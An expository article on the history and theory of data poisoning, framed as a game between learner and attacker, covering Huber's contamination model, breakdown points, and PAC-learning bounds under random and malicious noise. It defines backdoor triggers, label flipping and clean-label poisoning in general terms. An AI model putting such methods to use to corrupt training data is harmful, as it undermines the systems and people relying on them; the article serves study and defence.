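# Data poisoning as a game between learner and attacker: the contamination models and their early history

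## Training data, corrupted examples and games

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or wanted mail. A spammer who slips misleading messages into that collection changes what the filter does without touching its code. Statisticians worried about bad data long before anyone spoke of poisoning, but they mostly had in mind accidents such as a misplaced decimal point or a faulty sensor. Over about fifty years, researchers came to treat the corruption as the move of an opponent who picks false examples to do harm.

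*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), cites real cases involving such opponents, including those of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from its conversations with users, and of a group of extremists who submitted deliberately mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

### Learning from examples

An example is a description of some object, such as a message, usually with a label attached, such as "spam". The training set is the collection of examples that the learner receives. The clean distribution, written P, gives the probability of each kind of example when nobody interferes. The learner uses the training set to produce a hypothesis, a rule that assigns a label to any new object. The hypothesis is judged by its error on new examples, which is the probability that it mislabels an example freshly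 drawn from P. Error on the training set is not a good enough measure, because a rule that only memorises those examples can label them all correctly and still be useless on new ones.

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate learning from examples with a customs officer who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, colleagues search every traveller thoroughly, and the officer records the result along with traits such as hairstyle and nervousness. The officer then settles on a rule. The rule may be slightly wrong, which is tolerable. It may also be very wrong if the training period was unrepresentative, for example because a sudden fall in the local price of smuggled goods kept the usual smugglers at home.

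Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning uses two parameters. The target error ε bounds how often the hypothesis may be wrong on fresh examples, and the confidence parameter δ bounds the chance that an unlucky training set produces a hypothesis with a larger error. A customs service that lets an officer misjudge one traveller in five, and wants to be 98 per cent sure that one training period is enough to meet that standard, would set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.02. A PAC learner succeeds if, for every true rule in the class under study and every clean distribution, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that it produces a hypothesis with error at most ε.

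The definition goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which also required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps. His first version was narrower. The learned rule could miss some positive cases but could never classify a negative case as positive, and a single parameter h set the same bound, 1/h, on both the rule's error and the probability that learning failed. Valiant noted that two parameters would be more precise.

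Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, point out that requiring success under every clean distribution is less severe than it looks, because the same distribution supplies both the training examples and the fresh ones on which the hypothesis is tested. An example too rare to turn up in training therefore hardly matters in testing. With poisoning, the training and test examples no longer come from the same source.

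We can see how much damage that can do in the simplest learner. Suppose the officer considers N possible rules, one of them correct, and picks any rule that agrees with every traveller seen so far. Angluin and Laird show that m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ) travellers are enough. A bad rule, meaning one with error above ε, agrees with a random traveller with probability below 1 − ε, and so with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m. This bound is at most e^(−εm), which equals δ/N for this m. There are at most N − 1 bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with every traveller is below δ. With the officer's figures, 55 travellers are enough for a thousand candidate rules, and 89 are enough for a million.

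If one record is false, the correct rule disagrees with it, so the officer discards that rule and may find no other that fits every record. The proof is still sound, but the learner is useless, because ε and δ account only for what can go wrong in honest sampling, not for false examples. Theorists had to extend the model to include noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) divides these extensions into "benign" models, in which one random process affects all examples alike, and "adversarial" ones.

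### Poisoning and evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks at the training stage, when a system learns, from attacks at the deployment stage, when it labels new cases. Poisoning is a training-stage attack. In evasion, which happens at deployment, the attacker alters the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged.

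Evasion disguises an input to a trained system, while poisoning corrupts the data from which the system learns. A smuggler who cuts his hair and practises looking calm before he crosses a border is using evasion, and he has to do it again at every crossing. If a smuggling ring instead hides contraband in the bags of calm, short-haired tourists while a customs officer is still learning, it is using poisoning, and it distorts his judgement even of travellers the ring has never met. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, makes the same contrast and stresses how long the effect of poisoning lasts. The effect ends when somebody retrains the system on clean data.

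In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that carry a particular pattern, the trigger, and a label the attacker has chosen, then later shows the finished model inputs with the same trigger. The ring might send innocent travellers in red scarves through during the training period and dress its couriers in red scarves afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature for which the attacker needs control of both training and test data. They also list model poisoning, a different problem in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly and the data may be clean.

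### One false reading in ten

The smallest useful example of poisoning has no labels. A laboratory measures the same quantity ten times and gets 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. The mean and the median (the midpoint between the fifth and sixth readings in order of size) are both 10.0. Then someone replaces the 9.7 with 1,000. The sum rises from 100 to 1,090.3, so the mean jumps to about 109, far from all ten readings, while the median moves only to 10.05.

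Changing one of n readings by n times some distance shifts their mean by that distance, so a single false value can move the mean arbitrarily far. A false value's effect on the median depends only on which side of the middle it falls, so replacing the 9.7 with 1,000 does exactly as much harm as replacing it with 10.1.

A broken instrument could also have produced the 1,000, and the arithmetic would be the same. But an opponent chooses the value with the learner's rule in mind, which makes the example a game. A game has players, a set of moves for each, and a payoff for every combination of moves. Here the learner picks the mean or the median, and the opponent picks one reading and replaces it with any number the instrument can show, assumed here to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The learner loses the distance between the estimate and 10.0, the value that the clean readings give, and the opponent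 gains the same distance. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is always the other's loss.

A cautious learner makes the minimax choice, which is the rule with the smallest worst-case error. The opponent can cause an error of about 99 if the learner uses the mean, but only 0.05 if it uses the median, so the learner picks the median. The opponent can then do no better than replace the 9.7 with 1,000. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

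It makes no difference who moves first in this game, but a small change to the rules makes the order decisive. Suppose the learner has to use the mean but has time to repeat either the five morning measurements or the five afternoon ones, which removes any false value among them. The opponent plants a 1,000 in one of the two sessions. If the learner first announces a recheck of the morning, the opponent spoils the afternoon, and the error is about 99. If the opponent moves first, the learner sees which session is spoiled and repeats it, and the error is zero. Game theorists call a game in which one player commits to a move and the other replies knowing it a Stackelberg game.

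If neither player sees the other's choice, no pair of fixed moves is stable, because one player could always do better by switching. If both choose by tossing a coin, the expected error is about 49.5 and neither can improve on it alone, so the two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium. The learner can announce in advance that it will toss a coin, as long as the result stays secret.

The zero-sum payoff assumes that the opponent wants whatever hurts the learner, which is questionable. A spammer who wants one advertisement delivered gains nothing from the filter's other mistakes, and might prefer that it make none, because the owner will repair a filter that fails visibly.

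### Four questions about any contamination

The figures of 99 and 0.05 depend on the conditions set for the opponent, who could change one reading to any value the instrument can show, knew the other nine readings and the learner's options, and aimed to move the estimate as far as possible. A contamination model states such conditions precisely. It specifies which examples the attacker may change, what the attacker may change them into, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker is trying to achieve.

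The first covers both how many examples are corrupted and who selects them. Suppose two of the officer's 55 travellers are smugglers, and two records will be falsified. If the records are selected at random, the probability that they are the two smugglers' records is 1 in 1,485. An attacker can select those two deliberately, removing every example of smuggling from the training set by changing less than 4 per cent of the data.

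Some attackers can alter only labels (label flipping), while others can alter only descriptions (clean-label poisoning). *SAGE* rates the clean-label attack as stealthier because it passes an inspection that would catch a flipped label. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) combines both in one model, with one limit on changes to descriptions and another on changes to labels, and gets each pure case by setting the other limit to zero. The paper also covers a stronger attacker who can replace whole examples at will.

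Poisoning attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. *Exact Certification* assumes the attacker also knows the parameter values at every step of training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of this. Cinà and colleagues observe that in most black-box poisoning, the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model, works out the attack against that model and hopes it also works on the real one. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, it tests a system against the worst case. The assumption is much safer for defences than for attacks. A guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less and is otherwise no stronger, but an attack that needs full knowledge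 may be impossible for anyone outside the organisation that trains the model.

Finally, the attacker may aim to raise the overall error (an indiscriminate attack) or to change the prediction on chosen inputs (a targeted attack). Cinà and colleagues also distinguish attackers who want one particular wrong answer from those who would accept any.

Some sources divide the subject differently. Cinà and colleagues and the NIST taxonomy both use the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, with capability covering the first two questions together. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, uses goals, label visibility, attacker knowledge and type of training. None of these four headings is specifically about how the attacker gets the particular examples, which can matter more than how many are changed, as the two smugglers show.

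### Notation, and three views

The contamination rate η (eta) is the share of training examples that the attacker may corrupt. In the laboratory it was one in ten, so η = 0.1. The learner's error on fresh, clean examples must stay below the target error ε. Much of the theory concerns how large η can be before the learner can no longer meet that target. The original papers use different notation. The statistician Peter Huber writes ε for the contamination rate, Kearns and Li write β, and in *Exact Certification* ε is the limit on changes to descriptions.

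Three views of the problem formed between 1960 and 2010. In the early 1960s, statisticians treated corruption as chance error in measurements. Learning theorists followed in 1985, when Valiant, a year after his definition of learnability, let a worst-case opponent choose errors in the examples. Security researchers began studying the problem in working systems in the 2000s. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against programs that generate signatures for detecting computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

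## The statisticians' view, in which corruption is chance error

Statisticians around 1960 blamed bad data on tired clerks and faulty instruments. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, lists the usual causes: blunders in measuring, wrong decimal points, copying mistakes, and measurements of something that belongs to another population. He also collects estimates of how common these gross errors are. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8 to 12 per cent. In a study of seismogram readings, 5 per cent were definite gross errors and another 2 per cent were suspected. Hampel concludes that data sets with 5 to 10 per cent wrong values seem to be normal.

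In the statisticians' view, errors occur by chance, and nobody chooses them to do harm. The largest are often the least trouble, because an analyst who sees 1,000 in a column of tens will set it aside. The dangerous errors, in this view, are too mild for anyone to notice, so they stay in the calculation.

Hampel's example is a set of ten numbers from 1905, the differences in extra sleep that patients got from two drugs. Nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. "Student" used them in 1908 to illustrate his t-test, and textbooks later copied them as an example of normally distributed data. The mean is 1.58 and the median 1.30. Hampel tried nine other estimators designed to limit the effect of stray values, and all gave answers between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. If the analyst first drops the two highest and two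 lowest values, the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.79, about half as long. Most of the difference comes from the 4.6, which may or may not be a mistake.

### Two readings in a thousand

In *A Survey of Sampling from Contaminated Distributions* (1960), the Princeton statistician John Tukey argued that mild errors were worth worrying about. He returned to an old dispute over how to measure the spread of a set of readings. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean deviation is the average distance from the mean. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had favoured the mean deviation. Ronald Fisher answered in 1920 that it is only 88 per cent efficient on exactly normal data, meaning that the standard deviation needs only 88 readings to match the precision the mean deviation gets from 100.

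Tukey asked what happens when the data are almost normal. In his example, most readings come from a normal population with standard deviation 1, and a small share η come from another with the same centre and standard deviation 3. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) reproduces the page where he set this as a quiz. He told readers to think long and carefully about whether the contamination would improve or worsen the mean deviation's relative performance, then turn over two pages for the answer.

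The mean deviation gains very quickly on the standard deviation as contamination increases. The two measures are equally efficient at η = 0.0018, or about two contaminated readings in a thousand. (Tukey printed 0.018, and Kafadar credits Huber with the correction.) At η = 0.05 the mean deviation is twice as efficient as the standard deviation.

The standard deviation suffers more than the mean deviation because it squares the distances from the centre, so its precision depends on their fourth powers. These fourth powers average 3 in the narrow population and 243 in the wide one. Mixing in 0.18 per cent of the wide population raises the average from 3 to about 3.43, although the average squared distance rises only from 1 to 1.014. The sampling variance of the standard deviation, relative to its size, therefore rises by about 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the mean deviation.

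Nobody could spot the contamination by looking at the data. A thousand clean readings contain, on average, 2.7 values more than three standard deviations from the centre, compared with about 3.3 in a thousand contaminated readings. According to Hampel, of the statisticians Tukey asked, only Fisher expected the contamination to have a large effect.

Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with identifying that some standard methods are extremely sensitive to departures from their assumptions that look negligible. In Tukey's words, the practical concern was with "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality". Huber also notes that, before Tukey, Simon Newcomb had modelled measurement errors with mixtures of normal distributions in 1886, and Eddington had noticed that the mean deviation could do better in practice. Stigler (2010) remarks that authors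 in the field were almost obliged to cite Tukey's 1960 paper for many years.

The example is rather special, however. It concerns the spread of the data, and an estimate of the centre loses much less efficiency. Hampel puts the efficiency of the mean at about 70 per cent when η = 0.10 in Tukey's mixture. If 6 per cent of the data is trimmed from each end before the mean is taken, efficiency stays above roughly 95 per cent for η from 0 to 0.10. Since both populations have the same centre, the mean is still right on average, but less precise.

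### A game against nature

Tukey had examined one kind of contamination. Peter Huber began working on the subject in Berkeley in 1961. In a 1964 paper, he allowed for a family of possible contaminations and looked for the estimator that performed best in the worst case. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls Huber's paper the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

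The task is to estimate the centre of a normal population whose standard deviation is known. If we measure everything from the true centre, in standard deviations, the readings come from the distribution

F = (1 − η)Φ + ηH.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution and H is an unknown one. Each reading independently comes from Φ with probability 1 − η and from H with probability η. The statistician knows η. Nature picks H before the sample is drawn, so H cannot depend on the readings. Later models remove this restriction. Huber's main result also requires H to be symmetric about the true centre.

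The statistician's moves are what Huber called M-estimators. The statistician chooses a function ρ that assigns a penalty to the distance between a reading and the estimate, then takes as the estimate the value T that minimizes the total penalty, the sum of ρ(xᵢ − T) over all the readings. With ρ(t) = t²/2 the estimate is the mean, and with ρ(t) = |t| it is the median. The slope of ρ, written ψ, gives the pull of each reading on the estimate, which settles where the pulls cancel. For the mean, a reading's pull grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, while for the median every reading pulls equally hard and only the direction matters.

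The payoff is the estimator's variance in large samples. With n readings, the variance of T is close to V/n, where

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

The numerator measures how much the pulls scatter, and the denominator measures how sharply the total pull changes as T moves away from the balance point. Nature tries to maximize V, and the statistician tries to minimize it. Huber used the large-sample variance as the payoff because Nature can make the actual variance in a finite sample infinite for any estimate that stays within the range of the data. There is always a tiny chance that every reading comes from H, which is enough to make the variance infinite if H has heavy enough tails.

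For the mean, V equals (1 − η) plus η times the variance of H, so nature can make it as large as it likes by spreading H out. The statistician can stop this by capping the pull. Huber's choice, now usually called the Huber loss, is

ρ(t) = t²/2 for |t| ≤ k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 for |t| > k.

A reading within k of the estimate pulls on it in proportion to the distance between them, as in the mean, while any reading further away pulls with a constant force k, as in the median.

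Suppose the laboratory's ten readings from the earlier example have 1,000 in place of 9.7, and the instrument has a known standard deviation of 0.2. With k = 1.14, the cap applies to readings more than 0.228 from the estimate. The pulls balance at an estimate of 10.06, while the mean is about 109 and the median is 10.05. A false reading of 10.3 would have given exactly the same estimate.

### The saddle point

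Huber chose k by working out nature's best move. The least favourable distribution, F₀, has density (1 − η)φ(x) between −k and k, where φ is the normal density. Beyond those points it has exponential tails, (1 − η)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)), which fall off more slowly than normal ones. Since these tails lie above (1 − η)φ(x), nature can produce F₀ by adding contamination to Φ, all of it further than k from the centre.

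The total probability must be 1. The middle part contributes (1 − η)(1 − 2Φ(−k)) and the two tails together contribute (1 − η)·2φ(k)/k. Setting the sum equal to 1 and rearranging gives the equation that fixes k:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = η/(1 − η).

For η = 0.05 the solution is k ≈ 1.40, and for η = 0.10 it is k ≈ 1.14, so the cap has to start earlier when the statistician expects more contamination. As η approaches 0, k grows without limit and the estimator approaches the mean. As η approaches 1, k shrinks to 0 and the estimator approaches the median.

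To see that this is an equilibrium, we have to check that neither side can gain by moving alone.

Suppose first that nature plays F₀. For a known distribution, the maximum-likelihood estimator (the one that picks the centre under which the observed readings are most probable) has the smallest large-sample variance. Its pull function is −f₀′/f₀, where f₀ is the density of F₀. This equals x in the normal middle and k or −k in the exponential tails. The Huber loss has the same slope, so the statistician's best reply to F₀ is the Huber estimator.

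Now suppose the statistician plays the Huber estimator. Nature can raise V by making ψ² large or the average of ψ′ small, but ψ² is never more than k² and ψ′ is never less than 0. Both limits are reached when all of H lies further than k from the centre, as it does in F₀, so Nature also has no better reply than F₀.

Game theorists call such a pair a saddle point, and in a zero-sum game it is also a Nash equilibrium. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, states the theorem more generally: any symmetric distribution whose density has a concave logarithm can replace the normal one. Neither side needs to randomize here, unlike the laboratory that had to decide which session to recheck.

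The variances below show what the statistician buys. Each figure is V, the large-sample variance multiplied by n.

| Estimator | Clean data | Tukey's mixture, η = 0.10 | Worst symmetric H, η = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | no limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Huber estimator, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

On clean data the Huber estimator's variance is 8 per cent higher than the mean's, but its variance never exceeds 1.49 under any symmetric contamination at this rate.

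The shape of F₀ surprised Huber, who had expected much heavier tails. Against the Huber estimator, nature gains no more from a false reading at 2,000 than from one at 2, because the estimator caps the influence of both at k. But if the false readings were all near 2,000, the statistician could do better by switching to a rule that ignored them. With F₀, the false readings blend into the outer part of the good ones, so switching to another rule would not help.

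Many analysts simply delete outliers and average the rest. Loh points out that outliers are hard to recognise without a fairly robust initial estimate, and that several of them together can mask one another. Hampel describes simulations in which formal rejection rules did about as well as the best robust estimators when the bad values were distant and clearly separate, but considerably worse when there was only a little extra weight in the flanks of the distribution.

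Huber's opponent, Nature, is a mathematical device. A statistician who prepares for the worst H has a guarantee that holds for whichever H chance supplies, without having to know it. The proof does not depend on the absence of malice, so the guarantee would also hold against a saboteur who fixed a symmetric H in advance and kept to the rate η, though a saboteur would have no obvious reason to choose a symmetric H.

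### Lopsided errors

Hampel says that H is assumed to be symmetric for mathematical convenience. This assumption has a large effect on the conclusions, because symmetric errors cancel on average. They make the estimate less precise, which more data can fix. Errors that lean to one side bias the estimate, and more data then only makes the statistician more confident in the wrong value.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) showed this in a simulation in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*. They generated 10,000 normal samples for each setting, put the contamination at a single point four standard deviations above the centre, and computed the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around a Huber estimate with its cap at 1.345. With η = 0.10, the interval contained the true centre 91 per cent of the time for 20 readings, 67 per cent for 100 and 39 per cent for 200. With η = 0.20 and 200 readings,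 the figure was zero.

When η = 0.10, the estimate settles close to a fifth of a standard deviation too high, however many readings there are. The interval keeps shrinking, from an average length of 1.05 at 20 readings to 0.35 at 200, where it extends less than a fifth of a standard deviation to either side. The errors in these samples all happened to fall in one place, without a clever opponent to put them there.

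How small can a statistician make the worst bias? For the median the calculation is short. The worst H puts all its weight far out on one side, say the right. The median of F is then the point b with half of the total probability below it, and everything below it comes from the clean part, so (1 − η)Φ(b) = 1/2. The worst bias is therefore

b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − η))).

The bias is about 0.07 standard deviations at η = 0.05, 0.14 at η = 0.10 and 0.32 at η = 0.20. With 10 per cent contamination of this kind, it exceeds the median's ordinary sampling error once there are more than about a hundred readings.

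No estimator has a smaller worst case. The proof uses two possible worlds, one with the true centre at −b and one with it at +b, and a single density g. To the left of zero, g equals (1 − η) times the normal curve around −b, and to the right it equals (1 − η) times the normal curve around +b. With b as above, g has total probability 1. It arises in the first world if the contamination is added on the right, and in the second if it is added on the left. The readings then have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method gives the same answer in both and must be wrong by at least b in one of them.

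Fraiman and colleagues also credit this optimality of the median to Huber's 1964 paper. Huber therefore recommended different estimators depending on whether the contamination is symmetric. Fraiman and colleagues looked for a compromise, choosing the cap that gives the shortest interval containing the true centre 95 per cent of the time under any contamination, symmetric or not. At η = 0.10 the best cap is about 0.79 for 20 readings and 0.34 for 500. As the sample grows, sampling error matters less and bias matters more, so the best estimator moves towards the median. The interval extends 0.62 standard deviations to either side with 20 readings and 0.24 with 500, and more data cannot bring it below 0.14.

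This bias floor is probably the statistical view's most important result for the study of poisoning. It limits what anybody can learn from contaminated data, regardless of computing power or sample size. It is also fairly mild. For a single quantity, an attacker who controls a tenth of the data can force an error of about a seventh of a standard deviation in the median, even with no knowledge of the sample. In many dimensions, it is much harder to find an estimator that does comparably well and that a computer can run in practice.

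### How much contamination is too much

Hampel introduced a cruder measure, the breakdown point, which is the share of gross errors at which an estimator becomes completely unreliable. In 1983, David Donoho and Huber gave a version for a single finite data set. Their breakdown point is the largest share m/n for which replacing m of the n readings with any values at all cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far.

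The mean can tolerate no false readings, since a single one can move it by any amount. The median of ten readings can tolerate four, because the middle of the ordered list still lies among the good readings, but with five false readings it need not. A mean that trims 10 per cent from each end breaks down once more than a tenth of the readings are false and the false ones all lie on the same side.

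No estimator that shifts along with the data can have a breakdown point above one half. If half the readings are false, they can be an exact copy of the genuine half moved a million units to the right, and there is no way to tell from the data which half is genuine.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite, and a finite error can still be large. By the formula above, the median's worst bias is nearly one standard deviation at η = 0.40 and about two at η = 0.49, although the median has not broken down in either case.

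Huber came to think, with some regret, that the 1983 paper and Tukey's emphasis on very heavy tails had together led some people to exaggerate the importance of high breakdown points in regression. He considered uncritical insistence on a breakdown point close to 50 per cent as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure with one below 5 per cent. An estimator with a high breakdown point can need much more data to become precise. Tukey once proposed the mean of the shortest half of the sample, which withstands nearly 50 per cent of false data. Its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, rather than the usual square root, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

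The warning makes sense if Hampel's error rates are typical, because a procedure that can handle 10 or 15 per cent errors would then be robust enough. It makes less sense against an attacker who can submit as many false readings as he likes.

Hampel also admits that robust methods are the wrong tool for some problems, because they describe the bulk of the data. An average income for a population, for example, must count the few enormous incomes in full, and a method that caps them will give the wrong answer even if every record is correct. In such cases, he writes, the statistician can only take great care over the tails "and otherwise hope and pray".

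### Flipped labels

The statistical view also applies to learning from labelled examples if the errors occur by chance. Angluin and Laird introduced a model of this kind, random classification noise, in which each label is independently wrong with the same probability η and the descriptions are always correct. In the customs example, a colleague sometimes overlooks a smuggler's stash, or arrests an innocent traveller because somebody else has hidden contraband in his luggage. Angluin and Laird add that the model does not fit errors that also change the description, which can happen when examples are sent over a noisy line.

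Since one false record is enough to make the officer discard the correct rule, Angluin and Laird have him keep the rule with the fewest disagreements instead. Consider a rule whose true error is d. It disagrees with a record in two ways: the rule is wrong about the traveller and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η. The sum is

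η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the records. Any rule with error above the target ε disagrees with more than η + ε(1 − 2η). As long as η is below one half, these two shares differ by at least ε(1 − 2η). The noise therefore shrinks the differences between rules but doesn't change their order.

All the officer needs is enough records for the observed shares to come close to the true ones, and averaging takes care of that because the flips are independent. A standard bound on the averages of independent events shows that

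m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

records are enough for N candidate rules. With the officer's figures (ε = 0.2, δ = 0.02, a thousand rules), that comes to about 900 travellers if one label in ten is wrong, and about 14,400 if four in ten are. Without noise, 55 were enough. Much of the increase comes from having to compare frequencies, since a single contradiction no longer rules anything out. At η = 0.5 the gap vanishes and the labels carry no information at all.

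The officer needs only an upper bound on η that is below one half, not its exact value. Angluin and Laird show how to estimate such a bound from the data. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be very hard computationally, but they give a fast method for one important class of logical formulas.

So a learner can succeed even when 40 per cent of the labels are randomly flipped, while corrupting a tenth of the readings is enough to permanently bias the best estimate of a single number. The difference arises because random flips affect all travellers alike. Suppose instead that one traveller in four is a smuggler and the officer's colleagues overlook every one of them, so that a quarter of all travellers have a false label. If the flips had been random at that rate, about 2,300 travellers would have been enough to learn from. But here the rule "nobody smuggles" agrees with every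 record, although it is wrong about 25 per cent of travellers, and no number of further travellers will reveal the error. An opponent who can choose whole examples, not just labels, can defeat the officer by corrupting an even smaller share.

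## The learning theorists' view, in which corruption is the work of a worst-case opponent

Valiant (1985) introduced into learning theory an opponent who makes up whole examples. In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, he mainly studied which logical rules a computer can learn in a feasible number of steps. He also extended his methods to tolerate a certain rate of errors, which required a model of how errors arise.

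In his model, a biased coin flip determines the source of each example. With probability 1 − η, the learner receives a genuine example with the correct label. With probability η, an adversary makes up both the description and the label. Angluin and Laird call this the malicious error model, and most later authors call it malicious noise. Since chance determines which examples are false, an adversary that wants to erase the only two smugglers among 55 travellers cannot pick out their records, but it can write anything in the records it gets to replace.

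### A threshold for counter-examples

Suppose a smuggler is any traveller who meets every condition on a short list, such as being nervous and carrying a large suitcase. A customs officer doesn't know the list. He records twenty yes-or-no traits for each traveller and tries to learn the list using only the smugglers' records.

Valiant's method for honest data starts with all forty conditions, each trait and its opposite, and strikes out any that some smuggler fails. Real smugglers meet every condition in the correct rule, so none of those are struck out. The officer's final rule is therefore at least as strict as the correct one, and he never accuses an innocent traveller.

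One false record ruins this method. If the adversary files a record of a "smuggler" who meets none of the true conditions, the officer strikes them all out, and the remaining rule may fit almost everyone.

Valiant's remedy was to strike out a condition only when the share of records that contradict it exceeds a threshold. With plenty of records, a true condition fails in at most a share η of them, because only false records count against it. The true conditions therefore survive as long as η is below the threshold. Some false conditions will also survive, and each makes the rule miss a few genuine smugglers. At most twenty conditions can survive, since every record fails either a trait or its opposite. If the officer wants to miss fewer than 10 per cent of smugglers, each surviving condition can make him miss only about half a per cent, so he has to set the threshold just under 0.005. The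 method then tolerates about one false record in 201.

That is not much, and Valiant suspected that nobody could do far better. Kearns and Li quote his suggestion that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates".

### An adversary who saves assumptions

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the suspicion correct in 1988 and published the journal version in 1993. Their adversary knows the correct rule, the distributions of genuine examples, the error rate and the learner's current internal state. It has unlimited computing power, but does not know the results of the learner's future coin tosses or which genuine examples will come next.

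Kearns and Li made this last exception for convenience. A learner can also succeed by minimising disagreements with the sample, which requires no assumption about how the errors arose. They therefore add that the adversary gains nothing from seeing every example and every coin toss before it acts.

Kearns and Li had ordinary faults in mind. Their examples are an occasionally faulty teacher who trains an expert system, unreliable communication equipment, and hardware errors. Such faults may be rare but still corrupt the data badly when they occur, sometimes in bursts. Valiant's definition of learning made no assumption about the distribution of examples, and Kearns and Li thought it odd to give up that generality by assuming that errors take some convenient form. A learner that succeeds against a worst-case adversary needs no assumption about the form of the errors. In 1988 the adversary was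 a way to avoid such assumptions, much as Huber's Nature had been, and had little to do with security.

### Two rules and one stream of records

Kearns and Li let the learner ask separately for positive and negative examples, which here are smugglers and innocent travellers. The adversary controls a share η of each stream. The learner's hypothesis must have an error below ε on genuine smugglers and separately on genuine innocent travellers.

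Their Theorem 1 puts a limit on η: no learner can succeed unless

η < ε/(1 + ε).

The proof needs two rules that disagree in both directions. Let rule A be that everyone with a large suitcase is a smuggler, and rule B that everyone who is nervous is one. There are four kinds of traveller:

- u is calm with a large suitcase, a smuggler under rule A only.
- v is nervous with a large suitcase, a smuggler under both rules.
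- w is nervous with a small bag, a smuggler under rule B only.
- x is calm with a small bag, innocent under both rules.

In an example with ε = 0.10, if rule A is true, 10 per cent of genuine smugglers are u and 90 per cent are v, while 10 per cent of genuine innocents are w and 90 per cent are x. If rule B is true, u and w switch groups. When A is true, the adversary files a w whenever it gets a place among the smugglers and a u whenever it gets one among the innocents. When B is true, it does the reverse.

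With η = 1/11, the genuine records make up 10/11 of each stream. The officer's file on smugglers then looks like this:

| Traveller filed as a smuggler | Share if rule A is true | Share if rule B is true |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.091, all genuine | 0.091, all planted |
| v | 0.818, all genuine | 0.818, all genuine |
| w | 0.091, all planted | 0.091, all genuine |

The file on innocents matches in the same way, with x in place of v. The officer receives exactly the same mixture of records in both worlds.

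He still has to decide about u and w. If rule A is true, he must call u a smuggler and w innocent, because a mistake about either misclassifies 10 per cent of one stream and he must stay below that. If rule B is true, he must do the opposite. Giving both the same label fails under either rule. If his method gives the right answer for A with probability 1 − δ, it gives the wrong answer for B with at least that probability, so he cannot be right more than half the time under both rules.

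For a general ε, genuine records of the disputed smugglers make up a share (1 − η)ε of the data and planted records make up a share η, so the two are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary who controls a larger share can submit genuine examples in some of its places until the two are equal, so the proof also covers every higher rate.

A million records would let the officer measure the three shares very precisely, but the shares are the same in both worlds. More data normally helps by revealing small differences, and here there are none. More computing power would not help either, because the officer can only compute from the records, and every possible set of records is as likely under A as under B. Even knowing the adversary's full strategy would not help him.

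The theorem applies to any class that contains two such rules, as nearly all interesting classes do. In Kearns and Li's rough summary, 90 per cent accuracy requires data with less than about 10 per cent error.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a shorter version of the proof with one stream and only two kinds of traveller. The two rules agree about nine travellers in ten and disagree about the tenth. Whenever the coin allows, the adversary adds a record of a disputed traveller with the wrong label. At η = 1/11, nine records in every eleven are undisputed, and the other two describe the same kind of traveller, one labelled "smuggler" and the other "innocent".

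In both versions, the adversary draws its false examples from a fixed distribution and ignores the learner. The data therefore come from a mixture (1 − η)P + ηH, which is Huber's contamination model with labelled examples in place of measurements. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) writes Kearns and Li's model in this form. The proof also follows the same plan as the proof that no estimator has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. Kearns and Li call this technique the method of induced distributions.

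### How close a learner can get

The rule with the fewest disagreements does as well as Theorem 1 allows, if the data are unlimited. The correct rule disagrees only with false records, so with a share of at most η. A rule with true error d disagrees with at least (1 − η)d of the records, even if every false record supports it. It can therefore have the fewest disagreements only if (1 − η)d ≤ η, which means that

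d ≤ η/(1 − η).

At η = 1/11 the right-hand side is 0.10, exactly the error that the adversary can force. So the theorem's limit is tight, and an officer can reach it just by counting disagreements.

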